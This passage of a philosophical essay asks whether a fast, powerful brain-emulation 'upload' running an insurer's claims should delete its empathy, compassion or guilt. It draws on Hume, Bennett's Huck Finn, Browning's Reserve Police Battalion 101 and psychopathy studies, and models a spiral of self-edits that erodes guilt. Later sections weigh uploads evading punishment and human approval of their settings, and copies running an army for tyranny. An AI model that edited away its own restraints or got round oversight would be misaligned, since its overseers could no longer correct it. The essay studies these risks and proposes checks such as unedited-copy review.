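Persson and Savulescu think people can guide their empathy, because empathising with someone means imagining what it is like to be that person, which people can do deliberately. Someone who learns that he may be in agony later today imagines it at once and is afraid. If he may be in agony next year, he hardly imagines it, but he can remind himself that the pain will be just as real and deliberately imagine it. He can do the same for a stranger whose deformity repels him, once he recognises that the deformity doesn't make the stranger's suffering matter less. They call this reflective empathy. For large groups, they suggest imagining the suffering of one arbitrary member and reminding yourself that each of the others suffers just as much.

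The insurer's manager would have unusual opportunities to do this, because its mind runs so fast that an eight-hour day gives it 124,800 minutes of thought. If it spent one minute imagining the life of each of three million patients, it would finish in 24 working days. That would be impractical, since no claims would move for five weeks, but the manager could do the same for a random sample of a thousand patients, including some who never write letters, in under four minutes of ordinary time.

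Persson and Savulescu are more concerned with motivation than accuracy. They accept that people might devise fair policies best without empathy, but doubt that people would then carry them out. Bloom agrees that cognitive empathy alone doesn't make anyone care, since torturers have it too. He thinks compassion can provide the motive, but Persson and Savulescu say he doesn't explain where compassion would come from in someone without empathy. They think the easiest explanation for compassion's biases is that compassion depends on empathy.

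That inference is not conclusive, because both feelings might have the same biases for another reason, such as our tendency to pay attention to what is in front of us. The paper also accepts that someone who has often empathised in the past can develop a lasting disposition to help. For example, a man who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a bus has no time to imagine the accident. The manager has had empathy for decades, so its compassion might likewise continue after the empathy is removed. But the paper suggests that old biases will keep returning and that people have to keep correcting them. If the edit stopped the manager from being moved by what it imagines, it could no longer use imagination to make those corrections.

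Other researchers have argued that empathy is flexible. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, replies to Prinz by defending a role for empathy that people regulate. The psychologist Daryl Cameron thinks limits on empathy often reflect what people want. In experiments he and colleagues published in 2019, people repeatedly chose between describing a stranger's appearance and trying to feel what the stranger felt. They chose empathy only about a third of the time, mostly because it seemed like hard work, and chose it more often after hearing that they were good at it. In an earlier study by Cameron and Keith Payne, people felt less for eight victims than for one only if they expected to be asked for money. According to the Templeton Foundation, Cameron has since led a project to test whether simple exercises can increase empathy.

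If people neglect large groups because they fear the expense or the effort, the bias comes partly from self-protection, and deleting empathy would be an odd remedy. An upload could instead reduce the effort, for example by making shared distress fade sooner. However, most of these experiments lasted minutes and measured self-reported feelings, so they do not show that anyone can stay impartial through years of pleas for help.

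Bloom himself seems to favour adjusting empathy over deleting it. He imagines designing a child by genetic engineering, a case close to the manager's edit, and writes that he would be wary of removing the child's empathy. He would instead make sure that rational deliberation could shape and override it.

### Impartial concern and willingness to sacrifice

Research with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale suggests that the rival argument is wrong to assume that a mind with less feeling will be more impartial. The philosopher Guy Kahane, the psychologist Jim Everett and their colleagues published the scale in 2018 because sacrificial dilemmas measure only one part of utilitarian thinking. People rate how much they agree with its nine statements. Some concern impartial beneficence, such as the idea that we ought to make large sacrifices to help strangers. The rest concern instrumental harm, such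 as the idea that it is right to harm an innocent person if necessary to help several others.

Among ordinary people, agreement with one set of statements was only weakly related to agreement with the other. People who favoured impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern and to identify more with humanity as a whole. Those who accepted instrumental harm tended to have less empathic concern and stronger psychopathic traits. This fits the CNI model findings that callous people cared less about moral rules but no more about consequences.

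These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and someone who likes to seem kind may agree both that he feels for the unfortunate and that everyone should help strangers. The correlations also concern compassion more than shared distress, so they don't contradict Bloom. But they make it unlikely that a manager would become an impartial benefactor by deleting compassion along with affective empathy.

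### A mind that governs strangers

Most of the people the manager affects will never write to it. It sees them as rows in a table, so affective empathy seldom improves or distorts its decisions about them. The bias matters when someone who has the manager's attention competes with people who do not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the manager counts a stroke as a quarter as bad as a child's death. Forty strokes are then as bad as ten deaths, so an impartial manager would refuse the two-million-dollar drug and prevent the strokes. A manager that has seen the photographs will buy the drug if it gives the child more than ten times the weight of an unseen patient. Suppose affective empathy and compassion together give the child a weight of 15, compared with 1 for an unseen patient. If deleting affective empathy reduced the child's weight to 5, the manager would prevent the strokes. If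 compassion alone still gave the child a weight of 12, the manager would buy the drug. If the edit also removed compassion and nothing replaced it, every patient would have a weight of zero.

Prinz's blinders could reduce much of this bias without an edit to the manager. The engineers could strip names and photographs from requests before the manager compared them, as some employers do with job applications. But letters contain facts as well as appeals. The widow's complaint led the manager to discover that it had misread the rules, and a patient's description of a six-hour journey to dialysis may reveal a burden that the insurer's tables leave out. One copy of the manager could read the letters with its empathy intact and list the relevant facts, and a second copy could set the budget from that list. The first copy would sometimes exaggerate for people it pitied, so a third might have to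 check its list against a random sample of patients who had not written.

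## How power changes the danger

The engineers can strip photographs from requests, or have a second copy set the budget, only while the manager cannot overrule them. According to Premise 3, nobody could impose such arrangements on a very powerful upload. Hume asked what would protect the weak from the strong in a case like that.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species living among us that can reason but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for what we did to it. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could not own anything we wanted. Our compassion and kindness would be "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will".

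He says this because he thinks rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist only because they are useful. Two farmers of similar strength both benefit if each leaves the other's crops alone. A farmer who could take his neighbour's crops every year without trouble would get nothing from the rule.

The passage fits a powerful upload well, with ordinary humans as the weaker species. The insurer's manager is not that powerful yet, since its engineers can still switch it off. But if it also ran the police, the courts and the power stations, people could neither punish it nor offer it anything it couldn't take. On Hume's view, only its humanity would then stop it from taking their savings. Removing its affective empathy, compassion and guilt would remove that check, but removing only its guilt would leave much of the check in place.

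Hume's own examples suggest that the check is weak. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the "Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to the Indians, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. Those Europeans presumably had ordinary feelings. His other example is that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together were strong enough to keep up this tyranny, but Hume thought women could usually break the alliance by charm and persuasion. That works only if individual men care about individual women, so people could not win over an upload in this way if it had no affection for any human.

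Rationalists reply that power exempts nobody from justice. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes and rejects their view that the same moral rules bind every rational being, even God. Kant thought we must never use any rational being merely as a means, and Hume's weak creatures are rational. This seems a better account of what the manager would owe people, because robbing someone does not become fair when he is too weak to object. But people would also need the manager to act on the obligation.

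### Weighing a gain against a penalty

A simple calculation shows how power could change the effect of the edit. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose a harmful act would gain an agent *G*, the chance of punishment is *p*, the penalty is *F*, and guilt and concern for the victims make the act worse for the agent by *m*. The agent refrains if

pF + m > G

Suppose an agent would gain 10 from a harmful act and lose 30 if punished. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, the expected penalty is 15, which is enough to deter even an agent with no feelings. If power reduces that chance to 0.01, the expected penalty is only 0.3, and guilt and concern have to supply more than 9.7 to deter the agent. A harsher penalty would hardly help, because it would have to exceed 1,000 to deter the agent by itself.

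Now suppose guilt adds 4 to the agent's restraint and concern for the victims adds 7. The table shows the total restraint in each case, and the agent does the harm if the total is below 10.

| Feelings the agent has | Chance of punishment 0.5 | Chance of punishment 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and concern | 26 | 11.3 |
| Concern only | 22 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 15 | 0.3 |

An official with a 50% chance of being punished refrains from doing harm whether or not he feels empathy or guilt. The powerful agent refrains only if it feels both, so removing guilt alone would be enough to make it do the harm.

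Deleting both feelings lowers the total by 11 in either column. The official would start to commit harms that gain him between 15 and 26, and the powerful agent would start to commit those that gain it between 0.3 and 11.3. The powerful agent's change is probably worse, because people have far more chances to gain a little at someone else's expense than to gain a lot. The edit makes no difference to harms that gain the powerful agent more than 11.3, because it would have committed those anyway. Some people make this point when they argue that a human conscience is too weak to make any upload safe.

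Rationalists would add a term *k* for the agent's commitment to principle:

pF + m + k > G

If *k* is above 9.7, the powerful agent refrains even without guilt or concern. Sentimentalists could accept the new term but say that *k* falls to zero when *m* does, because principles move us only through our feelings. Kant would object to weighing duty against gain at all, since on his view the manager should refuse whether it stood to gain 10 or 10 million. An upload that refused regardless of the gain would be very safe, but it would be hard to tell in advance whether a particular upload would do so.

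### Callous people when nobody can punish them

In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, Osumi and Ohira (2017) tested something close to this calculation. They asked 348 Japanese students to imagine dividing 1,000 yen with another student, who was either a stranger or a friend. In the dictator game, the other student had to accept whatever he got. In the ultimatum game, he could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. On average, the students offered a stranger 372 yen in the dictator game and 493 yen in the ultimatum game.

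Students with more callous and manipulative traits offered strangers less in the dictator game, but raised their offers more when the stranger could reject them. A student one standard deviation above average on these traits would raise the offer by an estimated 158 yen, compared with 122 yen for an average student. Impulsive traits made no such difference. Callous students did not offer their friends less in either game, perhaps because they liked them or expected to see them again.

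The result fits the idea that callousness matters most when external restraint is missing. However, the effect is modest, the money was imaginary, and the students rated their own personalities. Smaller studies have had mixed results. Osumi and Ohira cite one in which callous offenders were ungenerous only in the dictator game, but it included just six such offenders. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, with 60 participants, found no effect of callous traits in either game.

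People can take advantage of the powerless without wishing them harm. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found that people low in honesty-humility, a trait that includes fairness and lack of greed, gave less in the dictator game but were as generous as anyone else when generosity was free. An upload without concern for people might similarly leave them alone when it had nothing to gain. But a powerful upload would often have something to gain, if only because it could use the electricity that heats a hospital to run more copies of itself.

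### Callousness with self-control

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people who score high on Factor 1 (callous and manipulative) and low on Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial) are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. Callous people with good self-control can plan for years, hide what they are like and rise to positions of power. They seldom get a diagnosis, because psychiatrists mostly see people who are in distress or in trouble with the law.

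The low correlations between Factor 1 and violence don't contradict this argument, since they mostly come from people who had little power. Kennealy and colleagues found that callousness added the same small risk of violence whether or not someone was impulsive. But impulsiveness may limit how much harm callous people do, because someone who insults his boss and forgets appointments is unlikely to reach high office.

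Callousness and impulsivity often occur together. Their correlation was 0.30 among the students Osumi and Ohira studied. If scores follow bell curves, about 60% of students who were more callous than average would also be more impulsive than average. That gives the public some protection, but not much, because the other 40% would be callous and fairly self-controlled.

The manager's edit would separate the traits completely, because it would remove concern for others and leave self-control untouched. A callous person also usually has to win promotion from colleagues, who may notice what he is like and vote against him. The edit would bypass this safeguard, because the manager would already have the job when it became callous, and its long record of decent behaviour would make people slow to suspect it.

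Althaus and Baumann's evidence about power comes largely from Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of a cruel personality in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. They also have in mind a broader group of traits than the edit would produce. Their "malevolent" people score high on some of the "dark tetrad" of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others for power or money. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Deleting guilt and compassion would not make the manager want to torture people, but it would remove some of what might stop a mind that already wanted to.

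Althaus suggests in *David Althaus's Shortform* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could both survive long reflection. A fanatic with very powerful technology might decide that giving up his beliefs was the greatest possible evil, and try to make the world fit them instead. The manager could have a similar problem if its plan for saving the health system were mistaken. Nobody else could make it stop, and its guilt might be the only thing that made it reconsider.

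### Whether character matters beside power

Perhaps almost anyone would behave badly with that much power. A reader raised this objection in a discussion of *What is malevolence*, an essay that defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. He argued that most people become much worse when nobody punishes them. His examples included the English enclosures, in which landowners made poor people poorer to enrich themselves, and colonialism, which decent people in the ruling countries failed to stop for centuries.

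A defender of the essay replied that rulers' characters still mattered. In the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, soldiers cut off the hands of workers who missed their rubber quotas, while in India the British governor William Bentinck banned the burning of widows. The reader answered that tens of millions of people had died in famines under British rule. Each side can choose its own examples, so they cannot settle the dispute, but they do suggest that ordinary compassion restrained rulers much less than their subjects needed. If so, the edit would remove a weak restraint, but rulers with even less compassion can be much worse, as in the Congo.

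Outrage in other countries helped end Leopold's personal rule of the Congo. So other people's feelings put some restraint on a ruler who seemed to have little of his own. If powerful uploads had all made the same edit, none of them would be outraged on behalf of humans.

Power may also weaken concern for others without any edit. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) reviews research suggesting that powerful people feel less compassion for others' suffering, read their emotions less accurately and act more selfishly. The review accepts some weak studies without criticism, including one claiming that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones, a result later researchers failed to reproduce. If the general finding is right, the manager would have less concern left to delete by the time it became very powerful, so deleting it would add less danger, but only because the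 manager would already be more dangerous.

Uploads could also lose touch with people because they think much faster. Some writers in the 2020s have worried that an upload would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity. To an upload running at 260 times human speed, a friend who telephoned once a week would seem to call every five years, and a minute's pause in the conversation would feel like more than four hours. An upload running at that speed would probably find its friends among its own copies and other fast uploads. Hume observed that we are naturally partial to ourselves and our friends, so an upload with normal human feelings might still come to favour uploads over humans.

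This also weakens the hope that uploads would be safer than other artificial minds because they start with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that uploads "aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI". Any safety advantage they have presumably depends on keeping the parts of a human mind that make people care about each other.

### Screening the first uploads

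Althaus and Baumann propose screening people for malevolent traits before uploading them, especially the first few, who might greatly influence what follows. Questionnaires and interviews would not be enough, because an intelligent candidate could lie. Former colleagues could help, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Althaus and Baumann hope brain measurements might eventually be harder to fake, for example by showing whether someone feels distress at the sight of pain. Deming and colleagues' review gives little reason to expect this soon, since most of the brain-imaging tests it collected found no relation between psychopathy and the region it examined.

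*What is malevolence* estimates that at least about 2% of people are psychopaths. If a screening test rejects 90% of them and wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration), about one in 440 of those who pass will be a psychopath, compared with one in 50 before the test. If psychopathic applicants lie well enough that the test catches only half of them, the figure is about one in 90. That is still an improvement, but if the engineers then make a million copies of a single successful candidate, one mistake could cause a disaster.

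Screening also doesn't prevent later edits. The insurer's manager might have passed every test because it felt guilt and cared about its patients, and then switched those feelings off. Althaus and Baumann warn that screening the first uploads would not permanently prevent malevolence, since competition and other pressures could change the population. So testers would have to repeat the tests, or someone other than the upload would have to control its settings.

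*Risks from malevolent actors*, which 80,000 Hours wrote for people choosing careers, draws on Althaus and Baumann's argument. But it only sometimes recommends working on the problem, because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### Selection among copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a more thorough kind of selection. Engineers could make thousands of copies of an upload, train them differently, keep the best and delete the rest. They could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, though most changes would impair the copies or make them mentally ill. They could also put copies through staged situations and watch the software run to learn their loyalties. They could then make any number of copies with the same known motives, and replace each one with a fresh copy before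 experience changed its values.

This method could produce reliably compassionate uploads, and Shulman suggests shaping early emulations in benevolent directions "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". But engineers could also select for obedience or speed. The manager's guilt takes up a tenth of its time, so a copy without guilt would do about 11% more work. Shulman expects cheap copying could push uploads' wages down until they barely covered the computers they ran on. In such a market, a rival that worked 11% faster could take all the manager's business, unless customers would pay more for a manager that felt guilt.

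Uploads that did not mind being deleted would have a larger advantage. Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. They would accept being replaced every evening by rested copies of themselves, which self-interested uploads would object to. Shulman also imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might hardly mind, because it could replace the dead copies once it had built more computers.

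Superorganisms would also weaken a restraint on tyrants. A dictator depends on soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse to shoot or may warn the victims. Shulman points out that copies of one mind could fill an entire army, police force and civil service, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. He thinks they could enforce a liberal constitution just as well as a permanent tyranny. But if the original mind had deleted its compassion before being copied, no soldier would refuse an order out of pity.

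Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replies that small groups share values much better than large ones, both within species and in human organisations. Copies that specialise in different jobs also learn different things and may be hard to merge again. If a superorganism keeps deleting its specialists to stop their values from changing, it will lose much of what they have learned. Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to coordinate uploads more efficiently than shared values would.

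### Uploads restraining one another

If Hanson is right, premise 3 is too strong. The manager might be far more powerful than any human and still need to rent computers from one upload, buy electricity from another and avoid robbing either. Its chance of punishment would depend on its equals, who could think as fast as it did. Shulman also describes how rival superorganisms might enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any team member could warn the outside world of a violation. The teams would regularly be reset to earlier saved states so they could not pass on what they had learned about the places they inspected.

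But uploads could keep the peace among themselves without protecting humans. Hume thought that rules of justice spread as societies deal with each other for mutual benefit, and lose their force where they stop being useful. If uploads needed each other but didn't need humans, his account would predict that they would be strictly honest with each other, while their treatment of humans would depend on whatever kindness they still felt. Similarly, European powers signed treaties with one another while they divided up Africa.

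Humans would be safer if uploads also depended on them. People might own the power stations, or build the computers so that a human had to approve any change to an upload's settings. These arrangements would raise the chance of punishment again, and in the example above, a chance of just over one in three would deter an upload with no moral emotions. But people would have to set them up before the uploads grew powerful, and a mind that thought so fast would have plenty of time to find a way around them.

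### Rulers with favourites

Power also removes the external restraints on harm caused by favoritism. Suppose two old friends of the manager run a failing hospital, and keeping it open would take money from better hospitals elsewhere. The manager would gain nothing personally, but its affection for its friends makes the rescue worth 12 to it. Guilt about the other hospitals' patients adds 4 to its restraint, and concern for them adds only 3 because it has never met them. With a 0.5 chance of punishment and a penalty of 30, total restraint is 22 and the manager refuses. If power reduces that chance to 0.01, total restraint falls to 7.3 and the manager gives its friends the money. A manager that had deleted all of its moral emotions would have no reason to help them.

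The argument that removing empathy or guilt would make an upload less harmful also becomes stronger as external restraint disappears. A ruler who feels deeply for one nation or one persecuted group can do enormous harm to others on its behalf, and an indifferent ruler would lack that motive. Which kind of ruler would be worse depends on what else the ruler wants. An indifferent upload with modest aims might do little damage. But one that wanted to keep growing would have a use for almost everything people own, whereas an empathetic upload's friendships would affect only some of its decisions.

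An upload that can weaken its feelings might also be able to strengthen some of them. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines people who care as much about everyone else's interests as about their own, and says they would need no property rules. Nobody has tried to build a mind like that, and one that shared the distress of three million patients might be unable to work. If the engineers could strengthen the manager's compassion for patients it had never met, without making it share their pain, it would be less likely to favour its friends, or to harm strangers when nobody could punish it.

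## Removing a feeling because it obstructs one's aims

An upload that could strengthen its compassion for strangers could also weaken it, and an upload with a backlog of work has more reason to weaken it. Brain injury and dementia take away people's feelings regardless of what they are planning, but an upload that edits itself would pick a feeling that was getting in the way of its plans. It would lose little if the feeling was a false alarm, but if the plan was harmful, it would be removing a restraint that was working.

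### Sympathy against principle

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described three ways such a conflict can end. He used "sympathy" to mean every kind of fellow-feeling, including affective empathy and compassion.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. Huck has grown up among people who treat owning a slave like owning anything else, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick, and when two slave-hunters ask about the man on his raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong, and he blames his own weakness.

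Bennett points out that Huck has plenty of arguments for turning Jim in and none for protecting him, only a feeling. If Huck could have deleted his sympathy in the canoe, he would have handed Jim over. Deleting his guilt would have made it easier to protect Jim, because he felt guilty for wronging Jim's owner. Guilt pushes people to follow whatever principles they hold, whereas sympathy can lead them to resist a bad principle even when they don't know it is bad. According to Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, the leading Nazis whom the Allies executed after the Nuremberg trials all died with clear consciences. He relies on what they said, and condemned men may hide their doubts, but guilt plausibly did little to restrain people who thought they were saving Germany. An upload with mistaken principles would therefore lose more by deleting its sympathy than by deleting its guilt.

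Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves praise, but Jim escapes the slave-hunters whichever side is right. James Montmarquet thinks Huck does not deserve it, because he never believes he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett's view that he does.

In Bennett's second case, a bad principle overrides sympathy. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told a group of SS generals that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying side by side, and praised them for enduring this and having "remained decent fellows". He warned them against becoming heartless as well as against breaking down, so he wanted them to keep their sympathy and kill anyway. Bennett thinks Himmler had sympathies of his own and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions from overriding them. This may be too generous, since a mass murderer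 has an obvious reason to describe his crimes as a painful duty. But if Bennett is right, an upload could keep its sympathy and still do terrible things.

The American theologian Jonathan Edwards offers the closest parallel to editing out a feeling. He believed that God justly condemns people to eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will watch without pity because they will know that God has none. Bennett infers that Edwards had either given up any sympathy that conflicted with his principles or never had much. Edwards tormented nobody himself, but he assumed that people can and should adjust their pity to fit their doctrine, which an upload could actually do.

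Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies instead. The poet Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. If he had deleted his pity on the way to the front, he would have seen the same deaths and had less reason to change his mind. But Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, and that someone who saw its horrors should not have let them turn him into a pacifist. He also values principles because they can stop people from behaving badly when they are angry or depressed and feel little for anyone.

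### The men who shot and the men who refused

The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose members had to choose between their feelings and their orders. Most were middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. According to Illinois State University, the battalion's roughly 450 members shot 39,000 Jews and deported another 44,000 to the Treblinka death camp in 16 months.

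Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, describes the first massacre by Reserve Police Battalion 101, in July 1942. The battalion had orders to send the young Jewish men of a Polish village to a labour camp and shoot the other 1,500 or so Jews, who were women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained this with tears in his eyes and said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others asked for a different job later in the day, loitered by the trucks or deliberately missed. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the battalion went on to kill, although almost all of them were horrified and disgusted at first.

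This is strong evidence that revulsion often fails to restrain people. Browning thinks the men mainly feared their comrades' judgment, because anyone who refused left the others to do his share. But revulsion did stop a few. One man shot an old woman and could not continue. Another kept going until the fourth round, then ran into the forest and vomited. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Ordinary Men*, Browning suspects that some of the men who stopped had ethical or political objections they could not put into words. A lieutenant who owned a timber business was among the few who explained themselves more fully. He told investigators that he did not need a police career and had known many Jews through his work.

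The battalion's superiors took the men's distress seriously because it made killing harder to organise. Officers supplied vodka at the shooting sites. After the first massacre, auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the worst violence, and the policemen more often forced Jews onto trains, so that others killed them out of sight. LitCharts reports that the superiors worried less about the few men with ethical objections than about widespread demoralisation, and that the gas chambers were partly meant to relieve the killers' distress. *book response* (2012), a reader's blog post, quotes Browning's account of Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS leader who fell seriously ill and had visions of the shootings he had commanded. Trains and gas chambers also let fewer men kill more people, so sparing the killers was not the only motive. Still, the superiors would have had less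 reason to adopt these measures if the men's feelings had never obstructed the killing.

Distance had a similar effect in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, which Browning discusses. A scientist told volunteers to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. About two-thirds of the volunteers went to the highest level when they could hear the victim, 40% when they could also see him, and 30% when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. Almost all of them complied when they only assisted while somebody else gave the shocks. The insurer's manager is more like the assistants, so its feelings may restrain it less than they would restrain a nurse at the bedside.

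The historian Daniel Goldhagen disputes that the policemen killed against their feelings. He thinks most of them believed that Jews ought to die. Zangwill considers the photographs of cheerful policemen weak evidence for this, since people pose for photographs, but gives more weight to survivors' reports that the men killed with cruelty and joy. He concludes that neither hatred of Jews nor social pressure alone explains the killings. If many of the men had little sympathy for their victims to begin with, the massacres show less about how easily people overcome sympathy.

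### When a feeling obstructs the right act

Feelings can also stop people from doing what they should. Bennett mentions a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy, she wants to keep hold of him, but he needs to be examined. A triage officer, who decides which casualties doctors treat first, may have to leave a dying man to save three others. If she keeps going back to him out of distress, all four may die. So when a feeling obstructs an aim, either the feeling or the aim may be at fault.

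The manager could say that, like the triage officer, it has to refuse some patients to save others. But killers say similar things. Himmler told his doctor that greatness had to step over dead bodies to create new life. We can learn more from the circumstances than from the justification. A surgeon's patient has usually agreed to the operation and expects to benefit, and the surgeon can be as upset as anyone afterward. Triage is harder to justify because the dying man gains nothing, but the officer can follow a public rule that doctors wrote in advance and that would apply to her too. The worst clause of the manager's dialysis contract is hidden on page 40, and the patients it harms have agreed to nothing.

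In Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript*, Browning says that he tries to study massacres dispassionately because nobody wants "a weeping surgeon". Occasionally a document shocks him so much that he leaves the archive until the next day. The manager could try something similar, with an edit that applied only to routine claims and ended with each shift. It would then still feel guilt when handling complaints and new contracts.

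### How one edit could lead to another

A temporary edit might become permanent. *Crash Space* (2015), a story by the novelist R. Scott Bakker, is about people who have almost complete control over their emotions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who commissioned it, concludes from it that guilt can regulate behaviour only if it is at least partly outside our control. Otherwise, we could turn guilt off whenever it stood between us and something we wanted. He adds that even a small reduction in guilt leaves a person with less reason not to reduce it again.

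Bakker uses the term "crash space" for problems that our mental tools seem suited to but cannot solve. Human conscience developed in creatures that could not adjust it at will, so it may fail in creatures that can.

For the insurer's manager, the spiral could go like this:

1. During a bad month, it reduces its guilt slightly so that it can settle more claims.
2. It notices no harm, partly because it now worries less about what it might have missed.
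3. Some of its reluctance to edit itself came from the thought of how guilty it would feel if the edit hurt a patient. That reluctance is now weaker.
4. The next reduction therefore needs less of an excuse.
5. When patients do start to suffer, the manager no longer minds enough to restore its guilt.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by Scott Alexander, uses Gandhi to illustrate the problem. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might accept the same money for a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money away. If someone then offers him another pill, he has slightly less reason to refuse. If each pill removed 1% of his remaining reluctance, 69 pills would halve it.

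A simple model shows how a brief period of pressure could start the spiral. Let *g* be the manager's remaining guilt, which starts at 1, and suppose each cut removes 0.1. The manager makes a cut if the benefit *b* is greater than its reluctance *r*. If all its reluctance comes from guilt, we might have

r = 10g

In an ordinary month *b* is 9, which is less than 10, so the manager leaves its guilt alone. Then a flu epidemic raises *b* to 11, and before the epidemic ends the manager makes two cuts, which lower its guilt to 0.8 and its reluctance to 8. When *b* falls back to 9, it is still greater than 8, so the manager keeps cutting until it has no guilt left.

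Now suppose that compassion and principle supply most of the reluctance and the cuts do not affect them:

r = 6 + 4g

After two cuts *r* is 9.2, so the manager stops when the epidemic ends. After three cuts *r* would be 8.8 and the manager would carry on. Its other motives make the spiral harder to start but do not rule it out. Those motives would give much less protection if each cut weakened compassion as well as guilt.

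Nobody has observed a mind that can edit itself remove a feeling because it obstructed its aims, but something similar seems to happen to ordinary people. Browning describes letters that a photographer in another police battalion sent home from Lithuania in 1941. At first the photographer could not bring himself to be tough and gave his bread to two young Jewish servants. When he told his wife about the mass shootings, he asked her to keep that part of the letter from their daughter. Within about four months he had filmed an execution and thought the film would be a fine souvenir for their children. The members of Battalion 101 also found killing easier after the first day. Browning found that when prosecutors questioned them some twenty years later, they mostly felt sorry for themselves and hardly mentioned their victims.

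These men lived among killers who approved of what they did, so the spiral had outside causes too. Many other people dampen their feelings without losing them. Doctors learn to stay calm around blood, and most still care about their patients, perhaps because an ordinary brain limits how far anyone can dampen a feeling. The process could also run in the other direction. A manager that strengthened its guilt might feel too guilty to weaken it again, and end up constantly rereading the rules.

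### What could stop the spiral

The manager could set a limit before the first cut, while it still fully cares about keeping to it. The title of Alexander's essay calls this kind of limit a fence. But guilt helps make people keep their promises, including promises to themselves, so each cut would also make the manager less likely to keep to the limit.

It would be safer to let an unedited copy of the manager decide on every cut after the first. In the model, this copy's reluctance would stay at 10 however many cuts the manager had made, so it would never approve a cut with a benefit of 9. The engineers could also make every edit expire after a day unless the copy renewed it. The copy would have to work under less pressure than the manager, or it too might decide that the epidemic justified the cuts. These safeguards would fail if the manager could overrule or delete the copy, as an upload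 beyond external restraint could.

A waiting period would help if it outlasted the epidemic, but a mind that fast might spend much of the wait looking for a way around the rule.

### Deleting noise or deleting values

Someone who cares about patients has a good reason to refuse an edit that they expect to make them indifferent to those patients, just as Gandhi has a good reason to refuse the pill that would make him a murderer. But the manager might still delete a feeling, even for its patients' sake, if it believed that it was deleting noise and keeping its values. It might agree with Harman that a good person does not need guilt, or with Bloom that compassion does not require shared distress.

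The manager could also have evidence that its guilt is usually wrong. Suppose it considers 1,000 decisions, of which 50 would do serious harm. It feels guilty about 40 of those 50 and about 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so 95 of the 135 warnings, or 70%, are false alarms. But deleting guilt would let through the 40 harmful decisions that guilt would have stopped. If each of these would kill someone and each false alarm only wastes an afternoon, the edit would do far more harm than good. People keep smoke alarms for the same reason, even though most of their alarms are false.

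People also struggle to tell whether their own feelings reflect their values or are noise. Huck thought his sympathy was weakness and his guilt was morally right. If he could have deleted either feeling, he might well have deleted the wrong one. The manager is better educated than Huck, but it too would be judging a feeling it wanted to be rid of.

If an edit removed only noise, an edited copy should refuse the same harmful decisions as the original and approve the harmless ones faster. The manager could let its engineers check this, and agree in advance to undo the edit if the copy approved serious harms that the original refused. If the manager rejected the test without a good reason, the engineers should suspect that it wanted the edit to change its decisions.

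### Who would want the edit

People who have never felt much guilt or sympathy would gain little from deleting them. The edit would appeal more to people who have these feelings and want to act against them. Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, an ambitious SS officer in Battalion 101, had crippling stomach cramps on days when his men had to kill. He hid his illness from his superiors and fought to keep his command. Browning thinks he desperately wanted to take part but was physically prevented by the cramps. Hoffmann later became an effective combat officer, so he was not simply afraid of danger. He would probably have been very glad to have the cramps removed.

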